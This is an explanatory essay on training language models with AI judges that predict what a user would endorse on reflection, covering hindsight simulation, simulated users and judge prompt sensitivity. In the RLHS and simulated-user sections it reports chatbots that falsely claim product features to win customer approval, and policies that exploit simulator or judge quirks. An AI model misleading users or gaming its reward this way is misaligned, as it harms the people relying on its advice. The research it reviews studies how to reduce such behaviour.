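The information the judge has about the person can matter as much as the reflection condition. Suppose 60 percent of people who send this message have no other savings and would, after a week, prefer A with probability 0.15. The other 40 percent have a second income and would prefer A with probability 0.65. The weighted average is 0.35, the endorsement judge's prediction. If the person mentions the second income, the same judge with the same prompt should return 0.65, and the reward gap changes from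 −0.62 to +0.62. The judge's prediction can also fail to reflect the information it receives, and the wording of the prompt alone won't show whether this has happened.

A stated goal would be especially useful for predicting what a user would endorse. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) describes GoalPref-Bench, a test with 250 scenarios in which a user's immediate preference conflicts with a long-term goal. GPT-4o wrote each scenario, including the goal, the preference and reasons for favoring either. The benchmark tests assistants and does not supply a reward, but a developer could use similar cases to check whether an endorsement judge takes account of a goal when given one. These cases would be easier for the judge than most real conversations, where people seldom state their long-term goals.

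In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), people did some of the reflecting themselves. In the first study, 21 participants watched a computer agent collect apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner, and considered whether it behaved respectfully. The language model GPT-3.5 asked each participant about selected examples, guessed which features mattered to them, and suggested others to consider. The participant replied and then explained their view of the example that the model was least sure about. The conversation took about 16 minutes on average. GPT-3.5 then used the whole conversation to predict how the same person would judge new examples.

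The judge that had the reflective conversation reached a balanced accuracy of 68 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. A comparison judge that had the participant's explanations but not the conversation reached 59 percent. In a second study, nine participants considered dilemmas for a self-driving car, and accuracy was 65 percent with the conversation and 53 percent without it.

This comes close to an endorsement judge, because participants labeled the test examples after the conversation, and some said it had changed their idea of respect. However, the judge given the conversation also had more text about each person, so the studies can't separate the effect of reflection from that of extra information. Blair and colleagues did not train a chat assistant on the results, and they leave language-model alignment to future work.

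The results also bear on whether a judge should model one person or many. In the orchard study, where participants disagreed a good deal about respect, a small neural network trained on everyone's labels scored 48 percent, no better than guessing. In the driving study, where they agreed more, a network trained on pooled labels scored 77 percent, more than the judge that had read the personal conversations, though the network also had many more labels to learn from. Pooling people's views is therefore reasonable for widely shared values, but it can erase differences that matter in personal advice.

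Even a developer who wants an average has to specify how to compute it. A judge asked about "the person" may consider only the most common lender, the one with no other savings, and return 0.15 instead of 0.35. The developer could instead describe several lenders, ask about each and average the probabilities to get 0.35, which corresponds to a reward gap of −0.62. Averaging the reward gaps gives −0.79, because the lenders without other savings have a stronger preference and therefore more influence on the average.

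### Should the judge reason first?

Lee and colleagues also tried having the judge explain which answer was better before it chose. They added the explanation to the prompt and then read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. On summaries, with the simplest instructions, this raised agreement with human raters from 76.1 to 77.5 percent, but the effect on dialogue was less consistent. Averaging over several sampled explanations lowered agreement. Giving the judge eight worked examples also lowered it, from 77.4 to 69.8 percent on summaries.

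These figures all measure agreement with people's immediate picks, so they are poor guides for a judge that predicts endorsement on reflection. Reasoning may help more when the judge has to work out what someone else would think over a week, but it may equally help the judge invent a convincing story about a lender it knows nothing about.

Reasoning can also make a judge too confident. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found this at Anthropic while developing Constitutional AI, a method that trains models on AI judgments guided by written principles. After the judge's explanation named a winner, the probability it gave was usually close to 0 or 1. They limited these probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, and the trained model behaved better. In the loan example, this would raise the endorsement judge's 0.35 to 0.40 and shrink the gap to −0.41, but training would still favor the same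 answer.

*CAMEL* (2026) describes a judge that reconsiders its first verdict only if its confidence falls below a set threshold. A prompt such as "think again" then leads it to reflect briefly and give a final verdict. Training rewards the judge when its final verdict matches the label in the data. If those labels record what people liked immediately, more reflection makes the judge better at predicting immediate approval. The judge's own reflection is separate from predicting what people would endorse on reflection, and a developer could have either without the other.

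### What to do when the judge is unsure

A verdict near 0.5 can mean that the lender would find the answers equally good, or that the judge cannot predict which they would choose. Either way, the soft label pushes the scores together. This is harmless for a single pair, but if the judge is uncertain about most personal questions, training will mainly reflect the easy ones. Developers can drop uncertain pairs, as many already do with near ties, or ask real people about them. Blair and colleagues did the latter, always asking the participant about the example with the closest probabilities. Developers of an endorsement scheme could do the same and ask some users again after a week, but they would have to wait for the replies.

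High confidence can mislead too, because the Bradley-Terry gap measures how sure the judge is, not how much the choice matters. If a judge is 95 percent sure that people would, on reflection, prefer the tidier of two otherwise identical answers, the gap is 2.94, almost five times the gap for the loan, where someone's savings are at stake. A developer could weight important pairs more heavily in the loss, or use direct scores that reflect stakes, but would then have to decide what counts as important.

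### How close published methods come

The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on hearts predicts people's reactions, but only to answers they have just read.

Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, also predict a reaction, without collecting any from users. They wrote 30 pleased and 30 displeased replies that a user might send next, divided evenly among three qualities: whether the assistant understood, was engaging and followed instructions. Examples include "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!" A language model then calculates how likely each reply would be after a given answer. For each quality, the reward is

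average log-probability of the pleased replies − average log-probability of the displeased replies

and the final score is the average over the three qualities. To train a policy, Zhang and colleagues had it write several answers to each request, kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and discarded pairs with equal scores. They then used methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. On one standard test, this improved the win rate of a small Llama model by 4.45 percent.

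This method asks a model to predict a person's response, as an endorsement judge would, but it predicts their immediate reply rather than what they would say later. A lender who hoped to hear "yes" is likely to thank the assistant for answer A. In principle, a developer could replace the immediate replies with messages sent a year later, such as "I'm glad you asked what I could afford to lose." Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and models have probably seen far fewer such messages than quick thank-yous.

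The judge in Constitutional AI can consider more than immediate approval, but it does not predict what the user would think. In the first phase, the model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles. In the second, as Anthropic's 2023 account explains, an AI judge uses those principles to choose the less harmful answer, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on its choices. One principle asks for the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give, which describes an ideal adviser rather than the lender a week later. A developer could add a principle asking which answer the user would endorse on reflection without changing the rest of the method.

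*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a judge can do with a very general instruction, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalized well from it. The resulting assistants were harmless and expressed no desire for power, though more detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms. This suggests that one abstract sentence can change what a policy learns. It is weaker evidence that "on reflection" would work for personal advice, because people largely agree that an assistant shouldn't want power but disagree about personal questions such as whether to lend money to relatives.

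Anthropic's current constitution, by Askell and colleagues, uses the standard of endorsement on reflection in a passage on user wellbeing. For example, if someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of it. Claude should also consider people's immediate desires and deeper goals, and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives, and the document calls moralizing disrespectful. Reflective endorsement is thus one consideration among several, and the document applies the phrase to reliance on Claude, not to every answer.

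According to Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the constitution at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to write example conversations and answers and to rank possible responses. These rankings can become rewards through the steps described above, but the announcement doesn't specify what question Claude answers when ranking responses. The constitution's text can also influence a model without a judge. In separate experiments, Anthropic researchers trained a base model on AI-written documents, some of which discussed who Claude is.

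No known published scheme trains a policy on a model's prediction of what a person would endorse under a stated reflection condition. Companies disclose little about their judges' prompts, so a company may already be using one. Denton and colleagues at Google found in November 2026 that developers do not yet systematically build evidence about long-term effects into training objectives, and that methods like Constitutional AI still generally judge isolated outputs. An endorsement judge that compares two answers to one message would also judge outputs in isolation. It could correctly predict that a person would endorse each of a hundred pieces of advice without predicting whether they would endorse having asked for all hundred. The closest published training methods show the judge a simulated outcome of the advice instead of asking it to imagine the person's reflection.

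## What changes when the judge is shown simulated consequences?

A customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. In the data given to the shop's chatbot, options A and C have 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438, while option B costs $1,010 and has no resolution listed. One version of the chatbot says that B has 8K resolution, and the customer buys B. Another version recommends C. A judge who reads only the conversations has reason to prefer the first version, because it seems to have saved the customer $428. The judge no longer has that reason after also learning what the customer took home.

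*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the source of the television example, builds a training method around this difference. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, a language model simulates how the purchase turns out, and the judge sees the result before giving feedback. This is close to the "known outcome" condition in the loan table, except that the developer supplies an outcome instead of asking the judge to imagine one.

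### Foresight and hindsight

Advice mostly helps or harms people through what they do after hearing it. Someone who rates advice immediately therefore has to predict its effects, and the advice can distort that prediction. Liang and colleagues define two values to separate the prediction from the outcome.

Let s be the state of the world when the conversation ends, and z the person's state of mind, including their beliefs. EU(s, z) is the total reward the person can expect from then on if the world is in state s and they act as someone in state of mind z would, with later rewards counting for less. Then

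foresight value = average of EU(s, z), weighting each s by how likely the person thinks it is

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), weighting each s by how likely the simulator thinks it is

The assistant's answer changes z. In the hindsight value, z matters only because it affects what the person does. In the foresight value, z also sets the weights, so an answer can score higher just by making the person more optimistic.

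In the loan example, suppose lending to a restaurant that succeeds is worth +1 to the lender, lending to one that fails is worth −3, and keeping the savings is worth 0. The real chance of success is 70 percent, but the lender believes answer A's false claim that nine in ten family-funded restaurants succeed. The foresight value of A is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6. After answer B the lender keeps the savings, so B's value is 0 and A scores higher. With an accurate simulator, the hindsight value of A is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2, so B scores higher.

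Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the judge needs to see. They assume a judge whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and who sees N steps past the conversation. What the judge has not seen can then shift the difference in value between two answers by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the factor by which each step's reward counts for less than the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 3.1 with ten steps and about 0.05 with fifty. The proof has no term for a simulator that shows the wrong future, so the case for tolerating an inaccurate simulator needs a separate argument.

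### How wrong can the simulator be?

That argument is about incentives. Liang and colleagues accept that a simulator will make mistakes, but argue that if the mistakes don't depend on the assistant's answer, the assistant gains nothing by trying to manipulate them. If the simulator is a language model, a developer can prevent that dependence by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The prompt would say that the lender handed over the savings, but not what the assistant had said about restaurants.

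In the loan case, this works when the simulator underestimates the chance of success but can fail when it overestimates it. If the simulator puts the chance at 60 percent, lending scores −0.6, which is too low, but nothing in answer A can change the figure and training still favors B. If the simulator puts the chance at 80 percent, lending scores +0.2. Training then favors whatever persuades the lender to hand over the money, and the false nine-in-ten claim is effective at that. An independent simulator removes the reward for distorting the judge's forecast, but not the reward for steering the person toward an action that the simulator overrates.

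Even a perfect simulator leaves some incentive to mislead, because a lie that leads someone to a good outcome can score well if the judge doesn't notice it. Kazeev and Phan discuss this kind of paternalism alongside flattery.

Sometimes the simulator has to read the answer. If a person asks for a message to their brother and sends it word for word, nobody can simulate the brother's reaction without the message, and a policy may learn which phrases make the simulated brother unusually forgiving. The simulator in an earlier scheme, MATRIX, also reads the answer. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024) describes how MATRIX takes a request and an answer, invents the people and objects involved, has one language model play all of them, and returns a written account of the consequences. That account can reveal harm to people outside the conversation,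 but the wording of the answer can also influence how the model describes the consequences.

Mistakes that the assistant and the simulator share are harder to spot. Suppose the assistant would give the nine-in-ten figure whenever anyone asked, and the simulator is a copy of the same model. Even without reading the conversation, the simulator produces nine successful restaurants out of ten. Training then doesn't reward the assistant for exaggerating, but it doesn't correct the error either.

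Comparing answers in hindsight ignores how bad a mistake would be, as in the example of Arthur's bridge, and even a perfect simulator would not solve this problem. It hardly matters for a television, because the television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. A developer could avoid the problem by simulating several outcomes for each answer and averaging their values before comparing the answers.

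### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues generated scenarios with three options for one product, such as a laptop or a refrigerator. Each product had eight features, each described as present, absent or unspecified. The customer had one absolute requirement and often wanted the cheapest option that met it. The chatbot usually knew the features, while the customer had to ask. Scenarios about restaurants and online courses used the same template, with features such as the freshness of the fish or the instructor's background, so all three subjects posed nearly the same problem.

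The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, chose an option or bought nothing, simulated the outcome and gave the feedback. For each assistant, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons, 10,000 of them for training. In each comparison, the simulated customer visited two shops and judged which shop's service was more satisfactory. It made this judgment straight after the conversations in one version of the training data, and after seeing the simulated outcome in the other.

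The paper calls the version without outcomes RLHF, but an AI judge supplied the feedback in both versions, so swapping human raters for a model can't explain the difference between the two assistants. The judge was given different information in each version but answered the same question about which service it found more satisfactory, without being asked to reflect or to predict what anyone would endorse.

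The researchers checked the results against a "true utility" calculated from the product data. Buying an item without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores up to 1, and the score falls the more the customer overpaid.

When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback with PPO, an algorithm that scores new answers as the policy generates them, simulated customers gave it a normalized satisfaction rating of 0.97, but their true utility averaged −0.71. With simulated hindsight, utility rose to 0.18 and satisfaction fell to 0.41. With direct preference optimization, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, immediate feedback produced a utility of −0.51. Immediate feedback did more harm with PPO, perhaps because a policy that keeps trying new answers has more chances to find ones that the judge wrongly rates highly. In the later version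 of the paper, published in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that simulated hindsight improved substantially on immediate feedback across all three subjects.

In an appendix, the researchers test the claim about inaccurate simulators by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, which simulated outcomes less accurately. With PPO, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71. A mediocre simulator was evidently good enough for this task. But the task involves facts that product data can settle, such as whether a dishwasher has adjustable racks, and no such record exists for what will happen to a restaurant over the next two years. Liang and colleagues don't report a sharper test of independence, which would be to give the same simulator the conversation and see whether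 the false claims came back.

Another appendix compares the AI judge with people. The researchers took ten scenarios from the training set, had 30 participants evaluate each, and used the majority's choice of shop as the human verdict. The AI judge agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a judge that agreed with majorities only three times in four would still match all ten about once in eighteen tries. Majority votes also hide disagreement between individuals. Participants chose a shop after the conversations, with no mention of outcomes, so the match is mainly evidence that the judge can imitate immediate approval.

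### Two hundred shoppers

Ratings from simulated customers are limited evidence about models trained on simulated customers, so Liang and colleagues ran a study with 200 people. They picked ten shopping scenarios from the test set and randomly assigned ten people per scenario to each of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and one on simulated hindsight. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price. Its replies had been generated in advance. Participants then either bought something or left, and rated their satisfaction.

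Next, buyers learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, though people who had bought nothing received no new information. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
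| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings of the two chatbots were practically the same, even though one left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. A company that tested the chatbots by asking customers how they felt at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer either one. Liang and colleagues found that immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the model trained on hindsight, but they found no significant correlation for the other model.

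The study's training used simulated outcomes, but participants learned what was actually in the product data, so the improvement carried over from simulated hindsight to real facts, at least within this invented shop. This is among the best evidence that a reward based on predicted later judgments can improve people's own later judgments.

The experiment was also a five-minute task with imaginary televisions, and nobody lost any money. It had 200 participants but only ten scenarios, so it covers less variety than the number of participants suggests. Nobody seems to have repeated it independently yet. Both assistants are small and old by the standards of late 2026. A current model might make fewer false claims under either kind of training, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to what would happen with one.

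### What the judge gained

In RLHS, hindsight gave the judge a missing fact, and the judge applied the same standard as before. A participant who needed 8K resolution before buying still needed it afterwards, and learned only whether they had got it. The lender's case can be like this, for instance when they see the brother's accounts. But a week of thinking could also change the lender's standard, leading them to care less about loyalty and more about their own security. No simulated outcome in RLHS includes that kind of change, so the experiments don't test whether a model could predict it.

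Hindsight also supplied only some of the facts. Under what Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, the customer learns about the item they bought but not about the others. In one of their examples, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight said that only A qualified, and the customer bought it. The customer overpaid by $180 but saw no reason to complain, because the dishwasher they bought did have adjustable racks. The lender who never learns the real failure rate of restaurants is in the same position.

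Liang and colleagues' remedy is "oracle hindsight", which gives the judge the full set of outcome information. For a shop, that means the product list. For the loan, it would mean simulating what happened to a lender who said no, and perhaps what the savings later had to pay for. That gives the simulator many more chances to be wrong. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture long chains of cause and effect. They also suggest personalizing the simulation, since the same outcome can matter more to one person than to another.

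Some of the effects spread beyond shopping. On a test of spotting fabricated content in answers to questions, Llama-3-8B scored 57 percent before the extra training, 50 percent after training on immediate feedback and 58 percent after training on hindsight. Training on hindsight did little to reduce sycophancy, measured by how far the model's answers shift when the user's stated preference changes. The sycophancy scores, in the same order, were 68.5, 70.0 and 66.7 percent, where lower is better.

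A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), measured indifference to the truth in the models that Liang and colleagues had trained on immediate feedback, and found further evidence that this training systematically increases it. That supports the claim that immediate feedback causes the problem, but it isn't a second test of whether showing the judge simulated consequences helps.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

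Other researchers simulate what the person will say next instead of what will happen to them. In the loan example, a judge who stops reading after answer B sees only a question, though the person wanted advice. Once the lender replies, "None of it, really," the question becomes valuable.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a reward. After each candidate answer, GPT-4o-mini played the user for a few more turns, with a fixed goal that the assistant could not see. The answer's reward was the average score of the conversations that followed it. That score combined success at the task with an AI judge's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length. In one coding example, a judge of immediate helpfulness preferred an answer that guessed wrongly what the user wanted. The reward based on the next two or three turns strongly favored an answer that first asked the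 user what they wanted.

In a study with 201 people writing documents, the resulting model raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time spent by 10.4 percent compared with Llama-3.1-8B without this training, either on its own or prompted to ask more questions. The study therefore tested the training method as a whole, while the comparison between immediate and forward-looking rewards used simulated users. Participants rated the chat and the document in the same sitting, so the results are evidence about whether the method improves conversations, but only indirect evidence about whether people still endorse the advice later.

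The training also made the model ask for clarification more often, even when the question was clear. On a separate test, it did so on about 53 percent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent for the untrained model, and on about 28 percent of clear ones, up from about 10 percent.

A longer simulation rewards whatever the developer scores at the end. *RLVER* (2025) describes training that uses changes in a simulated user's emotions as the reward, which is immediate approval spread over several turns. Kazeev and Phan warn about assistants that keep an escalating conversation emotionally rewarding when they should end it. They cite a reported case in which a speculative late-night chat grew into days of continuous use while the person's sleep and eating deteriorated, harms that a simulation would have missed if it had stopped after five happy turns.

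### Simulated people and real ones

These methods can't keep the simulation independent of the answer, because a simulated user has to read a message to reply to it. RLHS's outcome simulator doesn't need to see the conversation, but its simulated customer also has to see it to decide what to buy. Liang and colleagues' argument therefore applies to the model of the world but not to the model of the person. A false claim lowers the assistant's reward only if the simulated customer acts on it, so a customer warier than real people would leave the assistant unpenalized for lies that real people believe.

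Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the simulated user matters in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same AI judges and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, which is the usual method. Another was the same model after further training on messages real people had written to ChatGPT models. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with two of the assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

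The assistant that practiced with the role-playing model raised its score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that model, but it beat the untrained assistant only 50.6 percent of the time, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant that practiced with the simulator based on real messages beat the untrained one 58.1 percent of the time. Models playing users tend to be cooperative and clear, while real users ramble, leave things out and get annoyed.

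Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to improve as the models behind it become more capable. But Suh and colleagues found no significant gain from using a larger or newer model to role-play the user, perhaps because the simulated messages became more fluent but no more typical of people. Larger simulators did help when the researchers had trained them on real messages. These findings don't refute RLHS, whose simulated shoppers had a much simpler role and whose results held up with people. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) also describes UserRL, a set of training environments with simulated users, and reports that tests with real people confirmed its gains.

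Policies can also exploit a simulated user's quirks. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trains assistants to carry out tasks for simulated users. One of its simulators had very little randomness, so it tended to respond the same way each time. The assistant trained with it earned higher rewards, and sooner, than one trained with a more varied simulator, but its real competence declined. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users may agree with the assistant's mistakes, so that training rewards them. It proposes training the simulator too, to make it more like real users.

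That proposal faces a shortage of data when applied to reflective endorsement. Suh and colleagues could train their simulator on a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations. Such conversations show how people respond to advice as they receive it, but seldom show what they did with it, how it turned out, or what they thought of it a year later.

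## How does the judgment differ from an ordinary AI judge's rating?

RLHS gives the judge new information, but an endorsement judge usually gets the same message and the same two answers as a plain judge, with only the question changed. Training uses only the verdicts, so if the two judges rank every pair the same way, a policy will learn much the same behavior from either, even though the questions differ.

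A developer can find out what an endorsement prompt contributes by keeping the answers fixed and varying the question put to the judge. The baseline should be a plain judge rather than users' thumbs-up ratings, because a standard reward model may already avoid part of the problem with those ratings, as the best-of-N test by Sharma and colleagues suggested.

### Criterion, information and person

Asking an AI judge which answer a person would endorse after a week's thought, rather than which answer is better, can change any of three things: the criterion for a good answer, the information that goes into the verdict, and whose view the verdict represents (the person's instead of the judge's). A developer can test these changes separately.

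| Question about the loan | What differs from "Which answer is better?" |
|---|---|
| Which answer better protects the person's financial security? | Criterion |
| The restaurant closed after two years. Which answer was better? | Information |
| Which answer would this person choose right after reading both? | Person |
| Which answer would this person endorse after a week's thought? | Person, and perhaps the criterion |

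If the judge already switches from A to B when asked what this person would choose right after reading, the week of thought did not cause the switch.

Wording alone cannot supply information such as the brother's accounts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a similar gap in ordinary grading. AI judges came closest to human raters where the scoring guide referred to something visible in the text. They fell short where the guide's meaning seemed to depend on background knowledge, such as what essays by language learners are usually like, though the study could not rule out other causes. The lender's verdict also depends on facts outside the text, such as how secure their job is.

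### Why the flip rate is not enough

The simplest summary of the difference is the flip rate, the share of answer pairs on which the endorsement judge and the plain judge prefer different answers. A high flip rate shows that the new prompt changes many preferences, but not that it improves them.

In an invented example, both judges compare 1,000 pairs and differ on 120, a flip rate of 12 percent. The developer then collects ratings from people who have had time to reflect. On the 120 disputed pairs, people side with the endorsement judge 66 times and with the plain judge 54 times. The judges agree on the other 880 pairs. If people share that verdict on 700 of them, the endorsement judge matches people on 766 pairs in total and the plain judge on 754. The new prompt has changed 12 percent of the verdicts but raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

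Even that gain could be luck, since a split at least as uneven as 66 to 54 would turn up about three times in ten if the endorsement prompt were no better than the plain one. If people really do side with the endorsement judge on 55 percent of disputed pairs, a developer would need about 780 disputed pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level. At a flip rate of 12 percent, that means running both judges on about 6,500 pairs. The developer can save money by collecting human ratings only for the disputed pairs, since pairs on which the judges agree can't be used to tell which judge is better.

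The flip rate also doesn't show where the flips are. If 120 flips are scattered at random, the reward model will mostly average them out. But if they all concern family and money and favor the more cautious answer, they could noticeably change the policy's advice on those subjects.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge should keep its verdict when a change is irrelevant and alter it when the change matters. A developer needs to measure both, because a judge could score perfectly on the first by never altering its verdict, or on the second by always altering it. The researchers had seven judges assess whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and then edited the claims. The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5 percent of the edits that preserved the relevant meaning, but altered them after only 31.9 percent of the edits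 that, according to human annotators, called for a different verdict.

That experiment changed the text under review and kept the criterion fixed, but the same two measurements can test an endorsement judge. Its verdict should stay the same when the reflection prompt is harmlessly reworded, and change when the reflection condition changes in a way that matters to the person. In the loan table, a week of thought favored B and the brother's accounts favored A. A judge that still returns B with the accounts in its prompt is not using the reflection condition.

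### Do judges follow a change of criterion?

Early AI judges often confused criteria with one another. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found this in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* after sorting common criteria for good writing into 11 aspects and altering texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular aspect. According to a later review, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), judges frequently rely on their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the instructions in the prompt.

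Stronger judges follow a written principle fairly well. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested judges on 50 principles, such as favoring concise language without jargon. The judges ranked answers from ten language models by how well each answer followed the stated principle. GPT-4.1 ordered 82.5 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 63 to 71 percent for three ordinary reward models. GPT-4.1 had an advantage because it was one of four models whose combined rankings supplied the correct order, although human annotators checked the results. The principles also concerned qualities that a judge can find in the text, such as jargon, which are much easier to assess than whether someone will still endorse the answer next week.

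Yu and colleagues also trained a policy using one written principle and 2,000 requests, with no new human preferences. They instructed the judge to favor refusing harmful requests gently, suggesting alternatives and not refusing safe requests. The trained policy refused slightly fewer safe requests than the original model, and more of its refusals of unsafe requests offered constructive alternatives. As in Anthropic's test of "do what's best for humanity", a written instruction to the judge changed what the policy learned. However, Yu and colleagues' principle specified the desired behavior and its priorities, which "on reflection" does not.

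Weaker judges may barely respond even when their criterion is completely reversed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 conversations about health, kept each answer fixed and reversed the criterion that a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, had to apply. The verdict should have changed every time, because an answer that meets a criterion should fail its opposite. It changed in 16.8 percent of cases for one model's answers and 32.2 percent for another's, though a different language model wrote the reversed criteria and some may not have been exact opposites. Adding "after a week's thought" changes a criterion far less than reversing it does, so a judge like this could easily ignore the addition.

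Current reasoning models are much better at following rules, as Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. Under their rule, a judge could name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on something, the judge had to call the result undetermined. The researchers told six judges with reasoning switched off which answer had won on each of five criteria. The judges handled every clear case correctly but still named a winner in 9 to 81 percent of the conflicts. Whenever a judge chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the order, that answer had won on more criteria, even though the prompt forbade majority voting. In a similar test of three models with reasoning switched on, violations fell to 2 in 9,720.

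Reasoning did not make up for a missing rule. With the explicit rule for settling conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol named no winners. When the prompt left open how to settle them, it named a winner in 176 of 400 cases, and in 119 of those it gave no reason for ranking one criterion above another. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion. An endorsement prompt is prone to the same problem. In the loan example, loyalty to a brother conflicts with the lender's own security, and "after a week's thought" does not specify how this lender weighs them. A capable judge will still return a confident-looking probability, which may reflect the judge's own weighting rather than the lender's.

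A model may distinguish two criteria internally even when its verdicts on them are identical. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined the internal activity of two judges as they rated summaries. Small predictors using a few dozen internal features matched expert ratings better than the judges' own scores did in seven of eight cases. An endorsement judge might likewise encode relevant information that its verdicts don't reflect. Because the usual training methods use only the verdict, that information would not reach the policy.

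### How much can harmless rewording change?

A judge's verdicts can also change when its prompt is reworded without changing the meaning, and sometimes when the same prompt is run again. So some of the 120 flips in the invented example would probably have occurred even if the prompt hadn't mentioned reflection.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) separated the effect of rewording a prompt from the variation that occurs when the same prompt is repeated. It gave each of 25 judges the same item four times, twice with one wording and twice with another, and compared how often the verdict stayed the same across wordings with how often it stayed the same when the prompt was identical. When judges chose the better of two answers, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 4.5 percentage points. When they rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, it lowered agreement by 18.1 points.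 Coherence remained the least stable task even when the researchers collapsed the ratings into two levels, so the five-point scale does not fully explain the difference. A developer who wants direct scores instead of comparisons should check their stability first.

The averages don't show how much the judges differ. When choosing between two answers, Gemini 3.7 Flash changed its verdict between wordings about 3 percent of the time, and Llama 4 Scout about 15 percent. If the endorsement prompt flipped 12 percent of verdicts, a harmless paraphrase could account for that in Llama 4 Scout, but in Gemini 3.7 Flash it would suggest that the prompt had an effect beyond the change in wording.

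In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report a more severe problem. They gave AI judges five wordings of each instruction and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance. Agreement was 0.89 when the prompt was identical each time. With different wordings, it averaged 0.47 to 0.69 on objective tasks, such as checking whether an answer was correct, and 0.26 to 0.39 on subjective ones, such as judging whether a reply was interesting. Human annotators who received the same reworded instructions scored 0.80.

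Much of the contrast with JudgeSense probably comes from differences in the tasks and the measure. Subasic and colleagues mostly had judges rate single answers, and kappa discounts agreement that could occur by chance. The 4.5-point figure is a better guide to an endorsement judge that compares two answers. It may be optimistic, though, because predicting what someone would endorse on reflection is more subjective than judging a typical chatbot answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a much smaller study, also used comparisons and found that switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

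Subasic and colleagues found that combining verdicts from several wordings of the prompt made judges considerably more stable. A developer could do the same with an endorsement judge by averaging its probabilities over several wordings. This would reduce the effect of accidental differences in wording but would not correct an error that all the versions share.

### Judging for a particular person

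A judge can apply a criterion correctly and still predict the wrong verdict for a particular person. Pan and colleagues showed this without using an AI judge. They used a public dataset in which four people had compared the same answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and had also said which they preferred overall. The researchers tested their rule about better and worse criteria on the same 2,707 comparisons twice, first using each person's own scores and then using the average of the other three people's scores.

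| Scores used to predict one person's overall choice | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| The person's own | 0.6 percent |
| The average of three other people's | 28.8 percent |

Using one other person's scores instead of an average did no better. The rule stayed the same, so the errors came from whose scores it used. An endorsement judge that correctly predicts how most people would see the two answers could still be wrong about this lender more than a quarter of the time.

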